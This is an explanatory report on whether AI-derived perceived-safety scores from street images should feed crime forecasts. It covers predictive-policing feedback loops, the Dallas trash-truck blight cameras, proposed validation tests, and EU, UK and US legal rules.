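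Ensign and colleagues propose discarding a larger share of the crimes that officers discover in areas they patrol more often. Suppose 90% of patrols go to A and the rest to B, and officers find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Discarding 90% of the crimes found in A and 10% of those found in B leaves 9 in each, which correctly suggests that the areas have equal crime. In simulations of PredPol, each covering a year, the corrected forecasts varied around the right ratio, while the uncorrected ones fluctuated wildly.

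In the earlier patrol example, the correction would keep the error from growing, but it can't fix the safety score. A's share of the corrected records would stay at 50%, so A would get 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 54% of patrols every year, four points too many because of the score.

A police force could make this correction only if its records distinguished between crimes that officers discovered and crimes that the public reported. It would also have to assume that officers are equally good at finding crime everywhere. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the correction might fail if discovered and reported crimes don't follow the true crime rate.

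### Too many police or too few

The evidence from real deployments is more mixed than the simulations suggest. The Markup analysed PredPol's predictions and found that they fell disproportionately on low-income, Black and Latino areas, although PredPol has argued that its software can't violate civil rights in the way some other systems do because it doesn't use data on race. The disparity doesn't settle whether the predictions were wrong, since recorded crime may also be higher in those areas.

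In field experiments with predictive policing in Los Angeles, the share of arrests from each racial and ethnic group did not differ significantly between patrols that followed the algorithm and the control group. This is fairly good evidence that the algorithm did not make the racial balance of arrests much worse there. It doesn't show that the balance was fair, because the algorithm and the officers it was compared with could have had the same bias.

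Poor areas can also get too little police attention. *How crime data incompleteness shapes ethnic disparities in predictive policing* (Jiang, Liberatore and Preece, 2026) cites Rotaru and colleagues, who found signs of enforcement bias linked to poverty in Chicago. They trained a model on past crimes and arrests, then simulated an increase in crime. Predicted arrests rose in wealthier neighbourhoods and fell in poorer ones.

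Real arrests showed a similar pattern. Between February and the summer, crime in Chicago rose by roughly the same percentage in rich and poor areas, but arrests per crime rose in the wealthier areas and fell elsewhere. Rotaru and colleagues suggest that wealthy areas draw police away from poor ones when crime increases. They had no data on where officers were, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

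This seems to contradict the Oakland study, but they cover different offences. Police might search poor neighbourhoods too aggressively for drugs and still respond too slowly when someone there reports an assault. Drug records would then exaggerate crime there, while arrests for violence would understate it. A city therefore can't correct its data by assuming that records always overstate crime in poor areas.

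Jiang and colleagues tested how missing crime records affect predictions. They used Chicago data from 2022 to 2024 and HAGEN, a model that predicts whether each type of crime will occur in each neighbourhood. They deleted some or all of the records from selected neighbourhoods and compared the resulting predictions with the recorded crimes.

They counted a predicted crime that didn't appear in the records as potential over-policing, and a recorded crime that the model missed as potential under-policing. They weighted each error by the number of residents in each ethnic group. One false alarm in a neighbourhood of 10,000 people, 60% of them Black, would count as 6,000 towards potential over-policing of Black residents.

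Deleting crime records from neighbourhoods where one ethnic group was the majority generally reduced that group's share of potential over-policing and increased its share of potential under-policing, except in Asian-majority areas. Deleting records from Black-majority areas caused the largest changes. So if Black residents report fewer of the crimes against them, a forecast could leave them with less protection.

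These are errors in predictions, not observations of what police did. The method also assumes that a patrol affects everyone in a neighbourhood equally, although officers may stop some groups more often than others. Because the comparison uses recorded crime, a correct prediction of an unreported crime would count as over-policing.

Image scores could, in principle, help where people don't report crime, since a photograph doesn't depend on anyone calling the police. But where the scores disagree with reported crime, as in northern Stockholm, a city would need a victim survey before changing its patrols.

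### What police forecasts use now

Police forces can forecast where crime will happen without images. PredPol's model needs only the type, time and location of recorded incidents. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026) traces the popularity of such methods to the late 2000s, when the Los Angeles police began working with federal officials on forecasting.

The institute regards place-based prediction as an extension of hotspot policing, which concentrates patrols in the places with the most crime. Hotspot policing has strong evidence behind it, but the institute calls the results of predictive methods more mixed. In a randomised trial in Montevideo, cited by Jiang and colleagues, an American forecasting system did not reduce crime significantly more than local crime analysts did.

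Jiang and colleagues report that the United Kingdom plans to use AI to predict criminal activity and allocate police resources before 2030. The Montevideo result suggests testing whether any such plan, including one that uses street images, prevents more crime than the analysts a police force already employs.

### The Dallas blight score

Dallas is an example of a city that routinely photographs its streets and ranks what the images show. In December 2025, the city council approved a three-year contract for AI cameras on trash trucks, at an estimated cost of $2,556,000. The City of Dallas's *Dallas City Council Approves the Use of Innovative AI Technology* (2025) lists the purposes as finding illegal dumping, enforcing property rules and planning trash collection. Forecasting crime is not among them, though the city manager said the technology would help keep neighbourhoods "clean and safe".

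Fifty trucks each carry two cameras, one facing each side of the street. The cameras take photographs as the trucks drive their normal routes, and a computer vision system from the company City Detect checks the images for possible violations. These include tall grass, litter, debris and structural problems, according to TechSpot, citing city records obtained by the TV station NBC 5. Each flagged property gets a blight score from 1 (least severe) to 4 (most severe).

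City employees review the images before sending a notice or taking other action, but the score can affect which properties they look at first. *Dallas AI blight score* (Popular AI, 2026) describes an August 2025 council briefing at which officials discussed sending staff to properties with scores of 3 or 4 and educational notices to those with scores of 1 or 2. Reviewers can reject a false alarm, but they may never get to a serious problem that the software scored too low.

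By early September 2026, the cameras had flagged more than 21,000 properties, and the city had sent about 1,800 "courtesy notices" asking owners to fix a problem. On 18 September, *AI-powered cameras on Dallas trash trucks result in almost 4,000 notices* (Brown, 2026) reported nearly 4,000 notices and 57 citations. The city's goal had been around 5,200 notices a year.

A property violation can have little to do with danger. One resident got a blight score of 2 for the paint on a chimney. A city that added the blight score to a crime forecast would be treating chimney paint as a small sign of crime.

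NBC 5 also found that the citations disproportionately affected homeowners who might not be able to afford repairs (Corning, 2026, *New investigation finds Dallas AI code enforcement cameras may target low-income neighborhoods*). There were only 57 citations, so the exact pattern could easily change. The city says City Detect trained its models on images from different neighbourhoods and building styles to reduce biased detections.

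Citations could fall mainly on poor owners even if the cameras were accurate. Suppose the city sends 100 correct notices in a rich area and 100 in a poor one. In the rich area, 95 owners make the repairs, while in the poor area only 65 can afford to. If the city cites everyone who doesn't comply, it issues 5 citations in the rich area and 35 in the poor one. Removing bias from the image model would not change this, but offering help with repairs might.

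The Dallas system's trucks are meant to photograph the whole city about once every 30 days, whatever they found the month before. A high blight score therefore doesn't lead to more photographs of the same area, so the images avoid the kind of feedback loop that Ensign and colleagues studied in police patrols. A similar loop could still arise if the city started using citations to decide where to send inspectors, since they would find more violations where they spent more time.

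TechSpot reports that councilmember Chad West proposed cutting the cameras' funding, then put the proposal on hold after the city manager agreed to a hearing in December 2026. West thinks the cameras are useful for some purposes, such as finding illegal dumping, but wants the council to look into how they affect families and who can see the images.

### The case for repairs and lighting

Using street images to decide what to repair is easier to defend than using them to send police. A photograph can show a pile of tyres, and a worker can check that it is there before anyone acts. If the software is wrong, the city usually wastes a few minutes. A mistaken patrol, however, may lead police to stop or arrest someone, and the arrest then becomes part of the record.

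In Data-Smart City Solutions' *New Tools to Improve the Quality of City Spaces* (2026), Stephen Goldsmith, a former prosecutor and mayor, draws on the broken windows theory to argue that cities should find problems early. Dallas's chief data officer told him that about 80% of owners fix a problem after a letter from the city. If so, finding problems and notifying owners quickly could improve more properties than issuing more fines.

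Cleveland uses a similar system on a city car. By May 2026, it had surveyed about 158,000 parcels of land, which the city's technology chief said would once have taken 40 officers six months. This shows that cameras can save a lot of inspection time, but not that the repairs reduce crime. A city can justify removing dumped tyres without believing that it reduces crime.

For repairs, a system that detects specific defects is also more useful than a perceived-safety score. A crew can act on a report of dumped tyres at number 14, but not on a score of 4.2. A perceived-safety score could be more useful for choosing where to ask residents about lighting or walking routes, since people's feelings are part of what the city wants to improve. The city would still need to check the lamps at night before spending money.

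The effect of a mistaken low score also depends on how the city responds. New lamps and repairs may benefit a street that didn't need them, but fines or patrols harm the people who live there. Accuracy matters in both cases because money spent on the wrong street can't go to another, but the harm from a wrongly placed lamp is much easier to reverse.

### Reputation, house prices and investment

A low score could also harm a neighbourhood if it became public. Home buyers, shop owners and lenders might take it as a warning about crime and go elsewhere. If house prices then fell, owners would have less reason to pay for repairs, and the neighbourhood would look worse in the next set of photographs. It is unclear whether or how often this happens, and a city's score might add little to what buyers already believe about an area.

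There are some reasons to take the risk seriously. The randomised experiment described earlier found racial bias in how white people rate neighbourhoods, and people with that bias might treat a low score as confirmation. Language models' safety ratings also depend heavily on neighbourhood names, so an official list of unsafe-looking places could influence later models' ratings if it entered their training data.

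Keeping the scores private may not prevent this. Dallas created its blight scores to help staff decide what to work on, but NBC 5 obtained the city's records within months, and at least one homeowner learned their house's score.

A high score can also mislead. Someone choosing a flat from a map of perceived safety might pick an attractive central street without learning that it has a lot of theft. The book *How AI Sees the City* warns that visual AI could reinforce existing biases, according to *The promise and peril of using visual AI to study cities* (Dizikes, 2026). A map labelled "safety" seems particularly likely to do so, because most readers will assume that it shows crime. Labelling it as a map of how safe people think streets look in photographs would make that mistake less likely.

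## What should be tested, and what rules apply, before a city uses such a score?

Before a city uses a perceived-safety score in a crime forecast, it should check that the score matches local people's judgements, stays stable when the photograph changes, and improves the forecast. It should also check that the errors don't depend on who lives in an area, and that the results hold with crime data that depend less on policing. No published study seems to have run all five checks on one score, and the law mostly doesn't require them. The European Union bans some predictions about individuals, but the ban doesn't cover forecasts about places.

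### Five tests, in order

| Test | Pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among local raters | Different groups of residents rank streets similarly, and the model matches them almost as well as they match one another | Groups rank streets differently, or the model matches them much less well |
| Stability | The same streets score lowest with new photographs, other seasons and reworded prompts | Many streets join or leave the lowest group although nothing on them has changed |
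| Added value | Forecasts improve on past crime and census data in most districts held out of training | The gain is close to zero or comes from a single district |
| Errors by residents | Areas with similar crime have similar forecast errors, whoever lives there | Forecasts are too high, or miss more crime, in one group's areas |
| Other crime data | The results hold for homicides or victim surveys | The gain disappears, or the gap in errors grows |

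There are no agreed pass marks, so the city should set its own before it sees the results. A score that fails the agreement test could still improve a forecast, but the city shouldn't describe it as a measure of how safe residents feel.

### Agreement among local raters

The city would ask residents of the neighbourhoods it plans to score to compare pairs of local streets, then calculate a separate score for each group, such as men and women. Two groups' scores can differ just because each group cast few votes. A standard correction allows for this:

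corrected correlation = *r*_AB / √(*r*_AA × *r*_BB)

Here *r*_AB is the correlation between the two groups' scores, and *r*_AA and *r*_BB are the groups' reliabilities, meaning the correlation we would expect between each group's scores and its new scores if it voted again. If men's and women's scores correlate at 0.60 and each group's reliability is 0.75, the corrected correlation is 0.80, so some of the apparent disagreement was noise, but the groups still differ.

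Raters also need a way to say that they can't tell, because a forced choice hides how often people have no preference. *The urban right to AI*, a doctoral thesis on Montreal (Mushkani, 2026), describes a workshop where residents compared pictures from two image generators, one of them tuned to local preferences. Residents favoured the tuned generator in 700 judgements and the other in 300, but were neutral in 1,100. The tuned generator therefore won 70% of the decided judgements but only 33% of all judgements.

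Mushkani (2026) argues in *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* that every such benchmark should report how far raters agreed and how often they declined to answer. Mushkani measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. If two raters differ on 30% of images and would be expected to differ on 50% by chance, alpha is 0.4.

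In the Montreal benchmark described earlier, models generally did better where people agreed, so a low score on a disputed question may be due as much to the question as to the model. This evidence is thin because each scene had only one to three raters, so the "consensus" for some scenes was one person's opinion.

A city without many local votes might use a model trained elsewhere. *Bridging Geographic Bias in Urban Streetscape Inference via Lifelong Learning* (Zhang, 2026) describes a way to do this by adding cities to a model one at a time. The method keeps 2,000 images from earlier cities to preserve the model's accuracy on them, and it gives extra weight to the city where predictions are worst.

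Zhang trained the model on nine cities and tested it on Lagos, Mexico City and São Paulo. The model's rank correlation with people's ratings averaged 0.77, compared with 0.70 for the best existing method. Both figures are averages over seven qualities, only one of which is safety.

Zhang's claim that the method also makes accuracy more equal between cities is hard to assess because the paper gives the standard deviation of accuracy between cities as 0.094 in one place and 0.012 in another. The larger figure is impossible if the average correlation was 0.834 and the worst city's was 0.819, as the paper also reports. A city that imports such a model should still collect enough local votes to check it.

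### Stability across images, seasons and prompts

The simplest stability test is to score the same streets from two sets of photographs. A high correlation between the two sets of scores can mislead a city that acts only on the lowest scores. Suppose the correlation is 0.8, scores follow a bell curve, and the city picks the lowest-scoring fifth of streets. About 35% of the streets it picks using one set would not be picked using the other. Even with a correlation of 0.95, about 18% would change.

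Greenery tends to raise scores, so if the camera car visited one district in June and another in November, bare trees could make the second look less safe. The city should compare scores for photographs of the same places taken in different months. If the difference is large, it should leave out any district where it has only winter images.

For a vision-language model, the city should also test the score with reworded prompts that keep the same meaning, and repeat the test whenever the model changes. Mushkani points out that providers can update a model they host, which can change the results.

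Edited images allow a more precise test, because only one thing on the street is supposed to change. In the pilot study described earlier, Tang and Law used an AI editor to make 250 changes to 50 scenes, and 177 of the edits passed an automated check. A perception model trained on Place Pulse 2.0 then scored each scene from 0 to 10 before and after the edit.

| Edit | Valid edits | Average change in score | 95% confidence interval |
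|---|---|---|---|
| Repainting a crosswalk | 15 | +0.77 | 0.26 to 1.26 |
| Adding some greenery | 32 | +0.65 | 0.24 to 1.07 |
| Repainting lane markings | 30 | +0.49 | 0.05 to 0.93 |
| Cleaning surfaces | 38 | +0.35 | 0.03 to 0.68 |
| Removing litter | 25 | +0.30 | −0.13 to 0.74 |
| Repairing lighting | 8 | −0.23 | −0.60 to 0.17 |
| Pruning trees | 14 | −0.25 | −0.95 to 0.45 |

The largest gain came from repainting crosswalks, which has more to do with traffic than with crime. Repairing lights didn't clearly change the score, and the estimate was slightly negative. Tang and Law suspect that the model has learned a simple rule that more green means safer, which would also explain why pruning trees didn't help, even though it opens up the view. A city that judged its street works by this score would have more reason to plant shrubs than to repair lights.

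The results also varied by city. Edits raised the score by an average of 0.74 points in Santiago and 0.70 in San Francisco, but made almost no difference in Singapore and slightly lowered it in Abuja. Each city had only 31 to 40 valid edits, and the mix of edits differed, so these averages can't establish how the cities differ, but they are a reason to test locally.

The image editor may also change more than intended. Single edits moved the score by −3.6 to +3.8 points, which seems a lot for a small change to a street. A city that copies the method should include control edits, such as repainting a grey bin a slightly different grey. If those move the score as much as removing litter does, the test is mostly measuring effects of the editing process. In Mushkani's Montreal benchmark, all seven models agreed with people less on synthetic scenes than on photographs, which is another reason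 for caution.

### Added value in districts held out of training

To test whether the score improves crime prediction, the city builds one forecast from past crime and census data and another that also includes the score. It then compares how well they predict later crimes in districts whose data was not used to build either forecast. Testing on streets next to those used to build the forecasts can overstate their accuracy, because neighbouring streets tend to be similar.

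The average gain alone isn't enough to judge the score. Suppose the score raises the share of hotspots found by an average of 2 percentage points across ten held-out districts. If the changes are 3, 2, 4, −1, 3, 2, 0, 5, 1 and 1 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 3.3, so it is entirely above zero and the score passes. If one district gains 20 points and the other nine gain nothing, the average is still 2, but the interval runs from −2.5 to 6.5, which includes zero. The gain may then be due only to something peculiar to that one district.

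A clear gain can also be too small to matter. If the score changes three of the 200 areas on a patrol list, the city has to decide whether that change justifies buying, testing and explaining the score.

### Errors in areas with similar crime but different residents

For this test, the city pairs areas that have similar crime rates but different residents, as Nguyen and Lin did with Los Angeles neighbourhoods. It then compares the forecast errors in each pair with and without the score. Suppose forecasts for the poorer area of each pair, relative to the richer one, are one crime a year too high without the score and four too high with it. The score then adds three crimes a year to the error.

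The city should count missed crimes separately from false alarms, because too little protection and too many patrols are different harms that could cancel out in an average.

A test with few matched pairs of areas can't rule out a serious bias in a score. If the difference in errors has a standard deviation of ten crimes, the test would estimate the average gap to within about 4 crimes with 28 pairs and about 8 with eight pairs. A test with eight pairs could therefore find no significant gap even if a serious one existed. A very segregated city may not have enough matched areas to run the test at all, and I would count that as a reason not to use the score.

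### A repeat with homicides or victim surveys

All the tests on crime so far use police records, which can overrepresent the places officers patrol. Repeating the tests with other data would show whether the score predicts crime or policing.

Police record almost every homicide, but homicides are rare, so the city would have to pool several years of data or use large areas. Homicide counts are also a poor check on a forecast of theft, because a score could predict pickpocketing well and be useless for homicide without being biased.

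A victim survey can cover the same offences as the forecast, but it has few respondents in each area. Suppose a survey reaches 50 people in each of 400 areas, and 6% of them were victims in the past year. A typical area would have three victims among its respondents, and the 95% confidence interval for its true rate would be about 1% to 17%.

The city can avoid this problem by sorting the areas into five bands, according to how much the score raised or lowered their forecasts. Each band would have 4,000 respondents, which narrows the margin of error to about plus or minus 0.7 percentage points. The score passes if the areas whose forecasts it raised have more victims than implied by the forecast made without the score. The city has to ask respondents where each crime happened, because people are often robbed away from home.

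### What the remedies repair and what they leave

If a score fails testing, the city could try to repair it by replacing the first impressions of distant volunteers with those of local raters, who know the city. This doesn't remove local prejudice, and local raters may know a neighbourhood's reputation better than its streets. They are also still judging photographs. In Stockholm, scores based on residents' own votes only weakly matched how safe people felt where they lived.

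Scoring each group separately keeps the majority's view from hiding everyone else's, but it takes far more votes. At 25 votes per image, 1,000 images take 12,500 comparisons, since each comparison covers two images. Six groups would take 75,000 comparisons, or 7,500 people making ten each. Prompting a model to answer as a member of each group is cheaper, but nobody has shown that its answers match real groups' views.

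Separate scores also leave the city to decide whose score counts. In Mushkani's Montreal studies, discussion brought residents closer to agreement on some qualities of a street but didn't end their disagreements. If women rate an underpass unsafe and men don't, the city has a good reason to ask about lighting there, but it still doesn't know whether to expect more crime.

Covering people in the images and removing place names hides some cues about who lives there, but the housing is still a visible cue. The city can check whether removing names worked by prompting the model to identify where each photograph was taken. If the model often identifies the right neighbourhood, the neighbourhood's reputation may still affect the score.

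Recording plain features, such as broken lamps or boarded-up windows, makes the biggest practical difference, because residents can dispute the records and crews can fix the problems. But boarded-up windows are more common in poor areas, so a forecast based on them needs the same tests of added value and errors as the score. To identify broken lamps, the city would need repair records or a survey at night.

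Dropping the score removes its errors, and does little harm to the forecast if the score never improved it. Any bias in the police records and census data remains. Dropping the score seems the right default for patrols until it passes the tests.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI and requires measures such as risk management and human oversight for others that it lists as high-risk. For crime prediction, the Act mainly distinguishes between predictions about people and predictions about places. It bans systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely by profiling them or assessing their personality traits.

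The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* place location-based prediction outside this ban. One of their examples is a system that scores areas of a city using past crime rates and street maps to help police decide where to patrol. A forecast that uses a perceived-safety score would be very similar.

The exemption ends if the area's score becomes part of a person's profile. The table shows how different rules could apply to the same score.

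| Use of the score | Treatment under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Ranking areas for patrols, with no profiling of individuals | Not banned, and not high-risk in the Commission's examples |
| Predicting that a person will offend, based solely on a profile that includes their street's score | Banned |
| Supporting an officer's assessment of a suspect whom verifiable facts already link to a crime | High-risk |
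| Estimating a particular person's risk of becoming a victim | High-risk |

The AI Act Service Desk's *Law Enforcement* page gives examples of high-risk systems and excludes neighbourhood "criminality scores" if they don't involve profiling. These examples may still change, since the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out only in May.

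Under the Commission's examples, a system that predicts where crime will happen need not be high-risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says that a crime prediction system outside the ban will be high-risk. That fits predictions about individuals, but for places the Commission's reading seems stronger, because the relevant entries in the Act's list of high-risk uses concern risks to or from particular people.

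The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The Commission's guidelines on them are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), duties on the listed high-risk uses, including those in policing, start on 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if it doesn't.

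The same regulation lets organisations process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias in AI systems that are not high-risk, but only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary. A city could rely on this to compare raters' votes by ethnicity. Published census totals would usually be enough to compare forecast errors between areas.

Fair Trials' *Partial ban on predictive policing included in final EU AI Act* criticises lawmakers for not banning geographic prediction, which the campaign group argues reinforces racism in policing. A complete ban would also have covered simple forecasts from past burglaries, which are easier to defend. Lawmakers could have required tests of geographic prediction tools without banning them, but the AI Act does not require a police force to show that a perceived-safety score works before adding it to its patrol map.

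### Rules in the United Kingdom and the United States

The AI Act doesn't bind British police, but the Equality Act 2010 requires them and other public bodies to consider how their decisions affect people of different races and sexes, among other groups. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that a force had breached this duty because it hadn't done enough to check its facial recognition software for bias. A force that used perceived-safety scores without comparing errors between areas could face a similar challenge.

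American rules vary from place to place. Santa Cruz, California, an early user of PredPol, banned predictive policing in 2020 unless the city council finds that the technology is scientifically sound and won't perpetuate bias. A perceived-safety score would have trouble meeting that standard on the current evidence.

Most places have no rules this specific. Stateline's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* (2026) describes the situation nationally. In *NY lawmakers consider new rules for police use of artificial intelligence*, Wooten (2026) reports that at the end of November, New York legislators were still considering how much oversight to require.

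In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), the US Supreme Court held that officers can consider whether a person is in a high-crime area when deciding to stop them, but that this isn't enough on its own to justify the stop. If officers and courts treat a perceived-safety map as evidence of crime, a map that wrongly marks a street as dangerous could make it easier to justify stopping people there.

### Notice, appeal and public consent

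Residents have few ways to find out about a street's score or challenge it. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems, but a patrol map isn't on the list of those systems and makes no decision about a named person. Data protection and police law still apply, and someone officers stop can challenge the stop, but a resident who thinks the score is wrong may have nobody to appeal to.

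A public map of scores could harm a neighbourhood's reputation, so a city could instead publish the method and the test results, and give residents their own street's score and the photographs behind it on request. Residents could then appeal if a photograph is six years old or shows a building site that is no longer there, and the city would replace the photograph and recalculate the score.

One household can't opt out of a patrol on its street, so proposals focus on collective rather than individual consent. Mushkani's thesis proposes a civic "right to AI", which would include notice, a real share in decisions, access to documentation and a way to contest results. It also proposes contracts that allow audits and expire unless the city renews them. Mushkani's benchmark paper adds that affected communities should be able to renegotiate what a model is scored on, with a record of each version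 and the reasons for changing it.

These proposals have not been tested as institutions, and the Montreal studies behind them involved only 12 and 28 people. Participation also takes time, and the people who attend meetings may not be typical of those who live in the patrolled areas.

A citywide vote could approve extra patrols even if most of the people facing them were opposed. Suppose 20% of a city's residents live in areas that would get the patrols. If three-quarters of them voted against the measure, it would still pass with 60% of the vote as long as about 69% of everyone else voted for it. A fairer rule might also require a majority in the affected areas, although the people who most want protection may live there too.

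People voting on the score need a specific proposal, because "using AI to improve safety" could mean repairing lamps or sending more officers. For residents to reasonably accept or reject the proposal, it should state which score would be used, which decisions it may influence, the test results, and the date permission ends.
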